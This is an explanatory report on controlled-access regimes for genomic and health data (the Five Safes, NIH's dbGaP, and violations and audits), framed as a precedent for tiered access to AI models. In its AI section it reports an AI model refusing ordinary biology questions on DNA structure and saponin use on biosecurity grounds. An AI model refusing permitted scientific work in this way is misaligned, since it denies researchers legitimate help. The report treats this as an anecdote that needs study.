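# Controlled Access to Genomic and Health Data as a Precedent for Tiered Access to AI Models

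## Why some data and some AI models are given only to approved users

Under controlled access, an archive releases sensitive research data only to applicants whom it has approved and who have accepted conditions of use. Genomic archives have worked this way for nearly two decades, and so have many databases of health records. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now control access to their models' capabilities in a similar way. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want certain advanced capabilities. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposed similar vetting for the specialised tools that biologists use.

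### Why researchers want the data

A team that recruits patients for a diabetes study will also record their age, blood pressure and medicines, and another team can use the same records to study heart disease without recruiting anyone. Genomic and health research relies heavily on such reuse, as Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021) explain in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, and researchers often need to combine datasets from several countries. If one person in 10,000 carries a genetic variant, a study of 1,000 people will probably miss it, while a pool of 100,000 will contain about ten carriers. For the rarest disorders, even a single match can help. *Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018) describes the Matchmaker Exchange, a network through which an investigator with one unexplained case can find another investigator whose patient has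 a similar condition and the same suspect gene.

Public funders have also pushed researchers to share data. In 2003 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring a data-sharing plan from any researcher who sought more than $500,000 in direct costs. In 2007 it removed that threshold for genome-wide association studies, which search the genomes of many people for variants linked to a disease. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), NIH acted in large part because leading journals had published fraudulent results that nobody could reproduce. By 2012 open access was becoming the norm for large, publicly funded genomics projects, and *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* (Joly, Dove and colleagues, 2012) argued that restrictions should remain exceptional.

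Human data are the usual exception to open sharing because each record describes a person. A record may show a psychiatric diagnosis, an HIV test or a high risk of dementia. A genome also carries information about the person's parents, siblings and children, and the person cannot change it after a leak.

### De-identification and its limits

NIH's genomic policies require investigators to de-identify human data before sharing them, which means removing names, addresses, hospital numbers and other direct identifiers. The data usually remain participant-level, with one record per person, because totals and averages would be useless for most new analyses.

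Removing names from health records does not guarantee that nobody can identify the patients. If a file gives sex, year of birth, home district and the dates of each hospital stay, a neighbour who remembers the week in which a 71-year-old woman broke her hip may find only one row that fits, and can then read the rest of her medical history. Whether a record identifies someone therefore depends on what other people know and which other datasets exist, now or in ten years' time, and the file's custodian cannot check all of that. Custodians can blur dates or group ages into bands, which lowers the risk but makes the data somewhat less useful for research.

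A genome is harder to disguise because it is itself an identifier. Each person has two copies of the genome, so at a position where two variants are equally common, a quarter of people carry the first variant twice, half carry one of each and a quarter carry the second twice. Two unrelated people match at such a position with probability 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8. They match at all of thirty independent positions of this kind about once in six trillion comparisons, and human genomes vary at millions of positions. Anyone who holds a named sample of a person's DNA can therefore look for the matching record.

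Summary statistics can reveal who took part in a study. Suppose a study publishes only how common each genetic variant is among its patients, and someone already has a particular person's genetic profile. For each position, let *y* be the variant's share in that person's DNA (0, ½ or 1), *p* its frequency in the general population and *m* its frequency among the patients. The quantity |*y* − *p*| − |*y* − *m*| is positive when *y* is closer to the patients' frequency than to the population's. A participant's own DNA pulls *m* very slightly towards *y*, so the sum across hundreds of thousands of positions tends to be above zero for participants and near zero for others of the same ancestry. Showing that someone was in a study's patient group also reveals that they have the disease studied.

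After researchers showed that a study's summary tables could be used to identify its participants, the Wellcome Trust Case-Control Consortium, a British genetics project, began requiring anyone who wanted to see its tables to register. Dyke and colleagues write that the consortium considered the risk low but thought the precaution reasonable.

### Open, registered and controlled access

Archives manage these risks by sorting data into tiers. Under open access, anyone may download the data, usually without giving their name. *A FAIR guide for data providers* places the Personal Genome Project, whose participants disclose their identities along with their genomes, at the most open end of a spectrum.

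Registered access depends on who the user is, and nobody reviews their project. Dyke and colleagues developed this approach for the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international coalition that sets standards for data sharing. A user proves their identity and attests that they meet the requirements and will keep to the terms, and the system then authorises them. The user's home institution confirms that they are a researcher, or a colleague who has already registered through an institution vouches for them. One registration can give access to many datasets. The scheme relies on trust that genuine researchers will handle the data with care.

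Under controlled access, which some archives call managed or restricted access, the applicant typically asks for particular data for a particular project, and a data access committee (DAC) decides whether to grant the request. Schemes do not always fit the labels. All of Us, an NIH research programme, keeps whole genomes in its Controlled Tier but judges users mainly by their credentials, according to the National Academies. The user's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for the user's actions. The user completes training, passes an examination and posts a public description of each study.

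### From application to deletion

To get controlled-access data, a researcher normally searches an archive's catalogue, chooses datasets and submits a data access request that describes the planned research. In the system run by ELIXIR, Europe's infrastructure for life-science data, the lead researcher applies on behalf of all project members and agrees to the terms, according to *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation*. The request then goes to the data access committee (DAC) that the dataset's owner has appointed.

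The committee must verify the applicant's identity and decide whether the research falls within the permitted uses of the data. Those uses depend on what participants agreed to when they joined the study. If participants consented only to cancer research, the committee should refuse a request to use their data to study personality, however good the science is. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* describes this check as manual and hard to scale.

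If the committee approves, the researcher and their institution accept a data use agreement, the contract that binds the institution to the conditions. The institution's signature matters most. Dyke and colleagues note that a co-signing institution can be legally accountable for what its researcher does, and a university also has disciplinary powers that a distant archive lacks.

Once approved, researchers have traditionally downloaded a copy of the data to their institution's own computers. Some custodians instead admit them to a trusted research environment, a closed computing system where they can analyse the data but not take it away.

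Approved users must follow rules throughout a project. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* lists rules for users of NIH-supported platforms, including not to re-identify participants, not to share logins, and to report any accidental release. In the digital system that Voisin and colleagues describe, every permission has an expiry date, and the issuer may revoke it early, for instance when a researcher changes institution. At the end of the project, the agreement normally requires the institution to delete its copies of the data. If the researcher has downloaded the data, though, the archive must largely trust the institution to do so, because revoking a permission doesn't delete files from someone else's computer. Many custodians plan all these controls with the Five Safes, a framework of five questions about projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

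### The same difficulty in AI models

An AI model trained on biological papers or viral sequences can help a vaccine researcher, but it could also help an attacker. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon can also be used to make an antidote or a vaccine. For example, a company updating a vaccine needs to know how the virus evades antibodies, which an attacker could use to get around the vaccine.

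Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous questions, or add filters that block them, but these measures also block harmless ones. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. He and a colleague later asked several models about saponin, a compound that breaks open human cells, making the microbes in a patient's sample easier for a laboratory to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four freely downloadable models answered. This anecdote rests on a handful of prompts and doesn't show how often scientists meet such refusals.

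Leaving hazardous data out of training can make a model less useful for legitimate research. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without viral proteins. These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers scored how well each model ranked the effects of mutations that laboratories had already measured, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. In their largest model, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average score by 0.124 over 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and barely changed it over 186 sets on other proteins. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the score for the family that includes influenza fell by only 0.018. On this task, at least, filtering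 would reduce a model's usefulness far more for an HIV researcher than for an influenza researcher.

A more selective filter would hinder scientists less, but the National Academies doubt that anyone can build one. Nobody can reliably tell which data points lead a network to make a given prediction. Developers therefore cannot know in advance which data to remove so that a model cannot predict greater virulence but can still predict that a vaccine's carrier virus is harmless. Their main option is to drop large blocks of data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, however, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that the worrying data are a narrow subset of what biologists produce, although they call their examples preliminary.

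Developers make a redacted model by removing hazardous knowledge from a model or keeping it out during training. Maiwald and colleagues mention a training technique that can yield both a redacted and an unredacted model. It concentrates the hazardous knowledge in a small set of the model's parameters, which the developer then deletes from one copy. The developer can offer the redacted model to the public and a fuller one to vetted users, meaning people whose identity, affiliation or purpose has been checked beforehand. This is a form of tiered AI access, in which users get different capabilities according to who they are and what they need.

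The fuller version given to approved users can be the same model with fewer filters. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, has the same parameters as OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The fuller version can also be a separately trained model, such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

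Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, makes the same case for the hazardous data themselves. "Legitimate researchers should have access," she said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), but nobody should post such data where no one can track the downloads. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biology questions AI models refuse, recommends giving verified scientists under institutional oversight some material that other users would not get. It also notes that neighbouring fields already verify users by their institution, but that nobody has yet done so systematically for AI and biosecurity. Safeguards are still rare in specialised tools. One survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found them in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

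Vetting is meant to be one of several defences against a biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, places it within the first of four lines of defence. The other three are control of materials such as synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response that can trace an attack to its source.

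The National Academies liken All of Us, which keeps data, tools and users inside one managed system, to an access-controlled version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. They also point out that NIH's genomic policies mainly protect the privacy of the people in the data and do not deal with the hazards of sharing bacterial or viral data. An AI developer that vets its users is trying to protect people who are neither in the data nor using the model. Still, committees, universities and archives have spent years deciding whom to trust with sensitive data, and some of those decisions have gone wrong. Their experience may be useful to anyone who wants to give the public a restricted AI model and approved scientists a fuller one.

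## The Five Safes framework

A custodian who controls access to data must choose whom to admit, where they may work and what they may take away. The Five Safes framework groups these choices under five headings. It began in official statistics, and custodians of health data later adopted it.

### From four headings to five

In early 2003, the board of the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) considered a proposal for a virtual laboratory where academics could analyse confidential records under controlled conditions. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, recount that the proposal came with a framework of four headings: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. Data had no heading because ONS wanted the framework only for identifiable records. By 2008, its statisticians had added a fifth heading, safe data, so that the framework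 could also describe files that ONS anonymised and published.

Users first called the framework the "VML security model", after ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016), the first detailed guide, attributes the current name to a Google search by an unknown New Zealander.

### Strict and lax answers

Under safe projects, the custodian asks whether the proposed use of the data is appropriate. A strict custodian has experts read every proposal, check that it is lawful and ethical, and question the applicant about its public benefit. A lax one records only the applicant's name and address, or nothing. Strict review can also harm the public by blocking worthwhile studies, and Desai and her co-authors write that public bodies rarely count that loss.

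Safe people is about whether the custodian can trust users to handle the data properly. Custodians' requirements range from a mandatory course to clicking "accept" on a licence that hardly anyone reads. Desai and colleagues report that most errors by academic users are honest mistakes, and that most of the rest come from researchers who ignore rules they find inconvenient. They therefore favour training that explains the reasons for the rules, backed by penalties such as loss of access or funding. They knew of no statistical office that had prosecuted a researcher for misusing data. They also warn against treating seniority as evidence of trustworthiness. Data professionals suspect that senior researchers are less trustworthy, although there is no hard evidence either way.

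Safe settings covers how well the place of work prevents unauthorised use. The strictest settings are supervised rooms where the computers have no outside connection, and the laxest let researchers download the file to a laptop. Strict rules can also have absurd results. Desai and colleagues describe researchers who had to keep a file on one restricted server and destroy every copy at the end, including backups. To keep the file out of the nightly backup, they uploaded and removed it every working day.

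For safe outputs, the custodian considers whether published results could reveal something about a person. A strict custodian's staff check every table before release and hold back any with fewer than, say, ten people in a cell, while a lax custodian only sends researchers guidance. Desai and colleagues prefer to treat such thresholds as rules of thumb that a trained checker may override, because a fixed rule can block harmless results and let harmful ones through. For example, a table showing that all twelve men over 80 in a village have dementia meets a threshold of ten but still reveals each man's diagnosis.

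Safe data concerns how detailed the records are and the chance that someone could identify a person from them. One way to grade this is *k*-anonymity, which requires each record to share its combination of identifying values with at least *k* − 1 others. An intruder who knows those values for someone then has at most a 1 in *k* chance of picking the right record. A strict custodian might set *k* at ten and treat every category in the file as a possible identifier. A laxer one might set it at three and treat only age, sex and detailed location as identifiers. The laxest would remove only the names.

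### How one control makes room for another

The Five Safes framework sets no threshold for what counts as safe. Desai and colleagues write that "'safety' is a measure, not a state", so "safe data" is a scale that covers very revealing records as well as harmless ones. A custodian may have no controls under one heading if those under the others make up for it.

They advise custodians to discuss each heading separately at first, assuming the others can be met. For example, whether epidemiologists should have a dataset at all is a legal and ethical question that doesn't depend on the computer they use. The custodian then considers all five headings together and rejects the plan if the combination falls short. Steve McEachern of the Australian Data Archive compared the headings to the sliders on a stereo's graphic equaliser, where many settings can produce a good sound.

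Suppose a health agency holds hospital records, including those of a 71-year-old woman whose neighbour remembers the week she broke her hip. The agency could release the dataset in three ways. The controls below follow a comparison by Green and Ritchie.

| | Public download | Licensed file | Trusted research environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | No check | Online application | Reviewers assess each application |
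| People | Anyone | Users who accept a licence | Users who complete compulsory training |
| Settings | Any computer | User's own computer, with online guidance | Isolated system |
| Outputs | No check | No check | Staff review everything before release |
| Data | Fully anonymised | Little geographical detail | Direct identifiers removed |

The agency cannot stop the neighbour from opening the public file, so it must protect the woman by changing the data. It might show her only as one of several thousand women in their seventies who broke a bone that year. In the licensed file, it could give a narrower age band and the month of the fracture. It would still leave out her district, because researchers who hold a copy can be careless or forgetful, as *Using the Five Safes* explains on the framework's website. Inside the trusted research environment, the agency could keep the exact dates of her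 hospital stay, which a study of survival after hip fractures would need, because the neighbour cannot get in and researchers are not allowed to take her row out.

Anonymising a public file takes a large initial effort, after which each extra user costs almost nothing, while a trusted research environment costs money for every project, person and output it handles. Ritchie has suggested setting the level of detail last, when the custodian knows who will use the data, for what and where. Ritchie and Tava, in *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, consider whether a project's purpose should come first. The framework itself sets no order for these decisions.

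### The case against the framework

In 2020, while Australia's federal government was preparing to write the Five Safes into law, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts argued in *Not fit for Purpose* that the framework was fundamentally flawed. Green and Ritchie published the fullest reply three years later. They are not neutral, since Ritchie founded the secure data facility at ONS for which the framework was written.

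Culnane and colleagues object to the word "safe" because nobody can reach a state of safety. A custodian could have perfectly safe people only by admitting no one, and perfectly safe data only by deleting them. Green and Ritchie call this a straw man because the framework's headings are scales, and they are right that it doesn't demand perfection. But Culnane and colleagues also argue that different organisations cannot apply such a scale consistently, and that calling an activity "safe" makes it sound more attractive than calling it "low risk". Green and Ritchie themselves give an example, a British government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless.

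Australian privacy law already lets organisations share personal information with consent, or without it where a recognised public interest applies. Culnane and colleagues fear that the Five Safes' loosely worded tests will confuse these rules, or weaken people's rights if the tests replace the rules. Green and Ritchie place lawfulness under safe projects and see no need for a separate "safe law", which other scholars have proposed. Their position is reasonable where a strong privacy law exists, but weaker in South Australia, which put the Five Safes into a statute in 2016 and was one of two Australian jurisdictions without a public-sector privacy law when Culnane and colleagues wrote.

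**People.** Intelligence agencies vet their staff at great expense, and some of those staff still betray them. A data user may misuse data merely out of curiosity about a neighbour or former partner if the chance of getting caught is small. Green and Ritchie largely agree, writing in *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training* that good governance relies more on layers of control designed around predictable human failings than on trust in individuals.

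Desai and colleagues considered hostile use a serious concern only for data on the open internet, whereas Culnane and colleagues want custodians to plan for a determined adversary everywhere. In April 2026 somebody offered data from UK Biobank, a controlled-access health database, for sale online in China. One case cannot show how common such misuse is, but it makes Desai and colleagues' view hard to defend.

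Under "safe projects", a committee judges a project by what the applicant writes, and Culnane and colleagues point out that the applicant may lie or later change the plan. A company without access might also persuade approved researchers to link the data with its own. Culnane and colleagues also ask why a safe person would ever propose an unsafe project, which would make the "safe projects" test redundant. This argument is weak, because an honest scientist may well propose a study that goes beyond what participants agreed to. The point about changing plans is stronger. Green and Ritchie's questions about projects include what will happen to the data at the end, but the framework doesn't require a custodian to check on a project while it is under way. UK Biobank's oversight committee apologised in 2026 for having been too slow to police researchers' use of its data.

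**Technical protection.** A custodian may call data safe after removing the names, and the framework gives no reason to prefer a stronger method. Culnane and colleagues would prefer cryptography or differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results so that one person's record barely affects them. Formally, take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results. A differentially private procedure *M* must satisfy

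Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

If ε is 0.1, adding or removing someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. This guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, unlike the protection from *k*-anonymity.

Somebody must still choose ε, and a smaller value means noisier results. Green and Ritchie cite the statistician James Bailie's argument that the best choice depends on the other four controls. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, likewise treat differential privacy as one tool within the framework. Culnane and colleagues concede that differential privacy typically protects totals and averages, and that no technique has reliably protected detailed participant-level data. Researchers who need such data will therefore still need controls on people, settings and outputs. The criticism shows that a custodian can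 satisfy the framework's wording with a weak method as easily as with a strong one, but it does not justify dropping the framework.

**Settings and outputs.** A researcher who logs in remotely can take screenshots, and software can turn them back into data. Even in a supervised room, people can memorize what they see. Culnane and colleagues add that checking every output is expensive and doesn't scale, though they accept that a remote system prevents the loss of a whole file on a stolen laptop. Desai and colleagues argue that audit logs can catch misuse and that a convenient system tempts fewer people to break the rules. They also quote a finding that the first output-checking system based on rules of thumb cost about a tenth as much as comparable European ones. Desai's co-authors Ritchie and Welpton also contributed to that finding. These measures don't prevent screenshots, but copying a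 large database one screen at a time is slow and, as Culnane and colleagues acknowledge, risky for the thief.

Culnane and colleagues object that the framework treats risk as fixed at the moment of approval, although new datasets can make old records identifiable. The Australian Computer Society made a similar point when it proposed extra headings, including "safe lifecycle" for changes over time and "safe response" for accidents. Green and Ritchie doubt that more headings would help, because the boundaries between them would blur, and they say custodians can consider these matters under the existing five. The objection still stands because nothing obliges custodians to do so. It matters most for files that researchers have already downloaded, which a custodian cannot recall.

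**The equaliser.** Culnane and colleagues think a house of cards is a better comparison than a graphic equaliser. If a custodian wrongly trusts someone, that person can invent a project, photograph the screen and disguise the results, so a failure under one heading weakens the others. Green and Ritchie reply that the headings were never independent. They write safe use as

safe use = *f*(people | setting, setting | people),

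which means that how far a custodian can trust people depends on the setting, and how well the setting works depends on the people. Yet the 2016 guide has a heading that reads "Dimensions are independent". Its text explains that custodians can discuss them separately before judging them together, so the guide is less inconsistent than it looks. But the sliders of an equaliser don't move one another, and the comparison encourages the mistake that Culnane and colleagues describe.

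Their own comparison goes too far in the other direction. A careless researcher cannot post a file on a public website if the system never lets the file out. The setting then compensates for the researcher's carelessness, which is the most common cause of trouble in Desai and colleagues' account.

### Is safety measured or asserted?

The most important disagreement is about how to measure risk. Security engineers try to estimate the chance that a given attacker will succeed. Cryptographers, for example, describe a key as strong enough to resist a certain level of attacker until a certain date. Culnane and colleagues compare the Five Safes to a cyclist's helmet, lights and bell, which all help the cyclist but are of little use for judging the danger from a drunk driver. The driver stands for a dataset that an attacker could link to the released one.

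Green and Ritchie deliberately reject a numerical score for the Five Safes and regard the lack of quantitative measures as a strength, for several reasons. The value of a project and the honesty of a researcher have no common unit, and the controls affect one another in ways nobody can calculate. Moving from a licensed file to a trusted research environment also changes the kind of risk, so a smooth trade-off makes little sense. Software can calculate the risk of re-identification to many decimal places, but the result depends on guesses about the attacker's time, motives and knowledge. Users also change their behaviour in response to the controls, and the public tends to trust a number more than a description, even when the number is poor.

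Green and Ritchie make a good case against a single safety score, but a custodian can still measure many things without one. It can count the files that output checkers stopped and the copies of its data found on public websites, and it can pay an outsider to try to extract a record. The framework requires none of this. They also write a parody of a plan that uses all five headings badly. It skips ethics because the users are trusted, and leaves the data unaltered because the planners didn't recognise anyone in them. Green and Ritchie blame such plans on poor implementation. That is fair, but it means that a custodian's claim to follow the Five Safes is no evidence that its data are safe.

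Bailie and Gong describe the framework both as a theory that divides the risk of disclosure into five parts and as loose guidance for managing that risk, and they think earlier writers confused the two. The framework is still useful as a list of the places where things can go wrong, despite the criticism. But when it is used to reassure the public, "safe" is only an assertion until somebody checks it. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the British medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, criticizes the lack of any independent assessment of whether UK Biobank met the five tests. *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, by HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, supports the framework and calls for independent oversight and accreditation.

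### Adoption in policy and law

By 2023, according to Green and Ritchie, all the general-purpose research data centres that the UK government and universities ran for health and social science used the five headings to describe their controls. So did Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and the national statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway. France's secure data centre applied the headings to its existing rules to make comparison with other countries easier. The number of academic works citing the framework rose from 2 in 2014 to 96 in 2022. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation calls the framework "a huge success story" in *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, and wants custodians to consider any research project that uses public-sector administrative data against the five headings.

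The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 wrote much of the framework into law. It created accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs, overseen by the UK Statistics Authority, and let the level of detail in the data depend on those four. Accreditation requires an outside body to judge whether controls are good enough. The framework alone does not require this.

Australia went further by putting the Five Safes into law, but it achieved less. The Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 renamed them the "data sharing principles", and federal bodies must apply them before sharing data under the Act, as the law firm Holding Redlich explains. Green and Ritchie expected the scale of the Australian project to make it a benchmark for other countries. But by mid-2024 federal bodies had registered eight sharing agreements and, according to iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat*,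 had used the Act to create only one dataset, on disability.

The economist Stephen King reviewed the law for the government. His report, the Australian Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), concluded that the Act had not achieved its objectives. King blamed the law for being complex and prescriptive, for letting data-holding bodies choose not to use it, and for giving them unlimited discretion to refuse requests. He did not blame the five principles. He recommended a simpler law under which bodies would agree to share by default. The government tabled his report in Parliament on 3 March 2026, according to the law firm Maddocks (2026). In June the government was still considering its response, according to the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act*. Unless Parliament amends the Act, it will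 lapse on 1 April 2027.

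## dbGaP and the data access committees of the US National Institutes of Health

NIH shares genomic data mainly through funding conditions and contracts, and its system is far busier than Australia's. Researchers made about 47,200 requests for restricted data in fiscal year 2023, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The system began with one archive, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP).

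### What dbGaP holds

dbGaP stores studies that link people's genes to their traits. A genotype is the set of variants a person carries at the positions tested. A phenotype is anything researchers record about the person, such as a diagnosis, a blood pressure reading or a score on a memory test. The National Center for Biotechnology Information, part of NIH's National Library of Medicine, has run the archive since 2006. Anyone may read a study's protocol and description. The participant-level tables go only to approved users.

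NIH built dbGaP because it was paying for many genome-wide association studies and wanted other scientists to reuse the data. In an overview of its data-sharing policy, NIH argues that the public gains most if as many investigators as possible can use the data, on terms that match participants' consent. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* gives an early count of about 3,700 datasets and nearly 21,000 approved requests from investigators in 46 countries.

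NIH's Genomic Data Sharing Policy (2014) extended these expectations to large-scale genomic data in general. NIH now maintains or supports 28 repositories with participant-level human genomic data and restricts access to 21 of them. NIH officials gave GAO three reasons for restricting a dataset: participants may have agreed only to certain uses, the data may reveal something stigmatising or illegal, or someone with advanced methods might re-identify participants.

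### The Homer finding

At first, dbGaP let anyone download summary statistics, such as how common each variant was among a study's patients. In August 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues published a method intended to help forensic laboratories test whether a suspect's DNA is in a crime-scene sample that may contain DNA from many people. They mixed DNA from known individuals, measured the mixtures with chips that read very large numbers of variants, and could detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. They also pointed out that a study's table of variant frequencies is a mixture of the same kind, so it doesn't hide who took part.

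The strength of the test depends on the number of people in the pool, *n*, and the number of independent positions in the table, *M*. Each participant shifts the pooled frequencies towards their own values by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, while chance shifts them in proportion to 1/√*n*. Adding up the positions multiplies the participant's effect by *M* but the chance variation by only √*M*, so a participant's total differs from an outsider's by roughly √(*M*/*n*) standard deviations. With 100,000 positions and 1,000 patients, the difference is about ten standard deviations, which is unmistakable. With 100,000 patients instead, it is about one, and roughly one outsider in six would score as high as a typical participant.

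After the paper appeared, NIH began requiring approval from a data access committee (DAC) to see the summary tables. A scientist who wanted only the frequency of one variant among patients with asthma then had to file the same kind of request as someone who wanted every patient's genotype.

NIH later asked researchers about the benefits and risks of making summary statistics available, a question listed in its *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*. In November 2018, after ten years of restriction, it returned most of them to open access. Studies had grown much larger over that time, and the test had become correspondingly weaker against them. An institution that submits a study can still ask NIH to restrict its summary results if they are sensitive, for example because the participants come from a small, isolated community.

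NIH also had a problem with open data in its Sequence Read Archive, which anyone can use. The archive held microbial sequences from human specimens, and NIH discovered that people could deduce human sequence from the files because the cleaning software had missed some of it. NIH cleaned the files again and confirmed that 35 approved users had destroyed their copies. But because the archive had been open to everybody, NIH could not be sure that it had reached everyone who had a copy.

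### One request, from application to close-out

Suppose an epidemiologist at a US university wants to study kidney failure using a dbGaP dataset on 5,000 people with diabetes. The agreement that NIH has used since January 2025 requires her to be eligible to lead independent research. A student or postdoctoral fellow cannot apply, but may use the data under her supervision.

An investigator files a data access request that includes a one- or two-paragraph description of the project, called a Research Use Statement, and a summary for lay readers. She lists the senior staff on the project, including an information technology director who can vouch for the university's computers. A collaborator at another university must submit a separate request with the same title and statement. If NIH approves the project, it posts her name, her university and the statement on the dbGaP website, where anyone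 can compare them with what she later publishes.

The request then goes to the university's signing official, who has authority to bind it legally and usually works in the office that handles research grants. By submitting the request, the official assures NIH that the university has followed the law and its own procedures, and that an ethics board has approved the project if required. NIH (2026) estimates that a request takes the investigator 45 minutes and the official 30.

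NIH employees with expertise in fields such as science and bioethics sit on the data access committees. They check that the request form is complete and that the proposed use fits the dataset's use limitations, which the submitting institution drew from the participants' consent forms. If the participants agreed only to research on diabetes, the committee could approve a study of kidney failure as a complication of diabetes but not one of kidney failure in general. If they agreed only to non-profit research, it should refuse a request from a drug company. NIH may also reject a project that could harm participants, the groups they belong to or national security.

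The committees approve about 78% of requests. Some answer within three working days, although one scientist who responded to NIH's call for comments complained of two-month waits at the National Cancer Institute.

Once the committee approves a request, NIH's data use agreement, the Data Use Certification, takes effect between the investigator, her university and NIH. She may use the data only for the project she described. She may not try to identify or contact participants or generate likenesses of their faces. Nobody may sell the data or share them with anyone outside the approved request. A Certificate of Confidentiality also bars her from disclosing a participant's identifiable information in court without consent, with limited exceptions. If something goes wrong, she and the university must tell NIH within 24 hours and send a written report within three business days. NIH can end her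 access immediately.

Approval to use dbGaP data lasts one year. Before it expires, the investigator must renew the project or close it, and in either case report her publications, any patents and any violations. She must file an amendment to add a dataset to the project, and a new request for a new use. If she moves to another university, she must close the project before she leaves, and the new university must submit its own application.

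NIH learns how an investigator uses the data mostly from the investigator herself. She submits a statement before the work and a report afterwards, and during the work the data are on a computer that NIH does not run.

### Violations and sanctions

By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and identified 38 violations, a rate it gives as 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes every case. GAO later obtained figures for 40 more confirmed violations, four of which involved data without access restrictions.

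| Period | Type of violation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to July 2018 | Research or data access | 24 |
| | Data submission | 7 |
| | Publication before an agreed date | 5 |
| | Data security | 2 |
| July 2018 to May 2024 | No citation of the NIH database | 10 |
| | Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| | Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| | Research outside the data use limitations | 3 |
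| | Access by unapproved users | 3 |
| | Data not de-identified | 3 |
| | Other | 7 |

NIH's own software, file handling or committees, rather than users, caused at least twelve of the 38 earlier cases. One bug recorded a committee's refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. In four cases, a mix-up left restricted data labelled as available for any research. Participants in two of those cases had agreed only to research on particular diseases, and the data in the other two were for non-profit research only. A committee that relies on a wrong label can approve a project that the data's restrictions forbid, however carefully it reads the request.

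In seven of the other cases, users did research that they had not described or had not yet received permission to do. One user emailed unencrypted data to colleagues, and another posted participants' attributes on a public database website. A third gave the data to a journal's editorial staff because the journal wanted them for peer review. None of the 38 accounts describes anyone stealing data or trying to identify a participant.

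NIH suspended users in 14 of the 38 cases, for between one and six months. The length of the suspensions did not closely follow the harm to participants. In three cases, NIH suspended users for six months for publishing or presenting results too early, although it says such violations have no impact on the protection of participants. Users whose research went against participants' consent also received six-month suspensions. Other users who did unapproved research received three-month suspensions, including one who had noticed the mistake and reported it.

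In the later period NIH imposed penalties in only eight of the 40 cases, and often imposed none on researchers who reported a violation themselves and corrected it quickly. That leniency makes sense because NIH depends on researchers to report their own violations.

The 0.1% rate includes only the violations NIH found out about. The agency learned of the later ones from its reviews of renewal and close-out reports, from researchers who reported themselves, and from whistleblowers. The rate also counts each incident as one request, though one incident can involve many users. In one case, an investigator submitted records of 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing, and 64 approved users downloaded them before NIH had the copies destroyed.

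In *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026), the New York Times used government records to count at least 63 incidents since 2007. The two lists contain 78 violations, or 63 without the five early publications and the ten missing citations, which may be how the newspaper reached its figure. The Times also reported that NIH relies heavily on good-faith pledges of compliance.

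### What auditors found

GAO similarly found that NIH does not check whether approved users encrypt their data or restrict physical access to their servers unless it already suspects an incident. NIH officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be hard because the agency oversees so much research. GAO accepted that resources are limited, but pointed out that NIH could use the renewal requests and progress reports it already collects. It recommended that NIH start monitoring compliance proactively.

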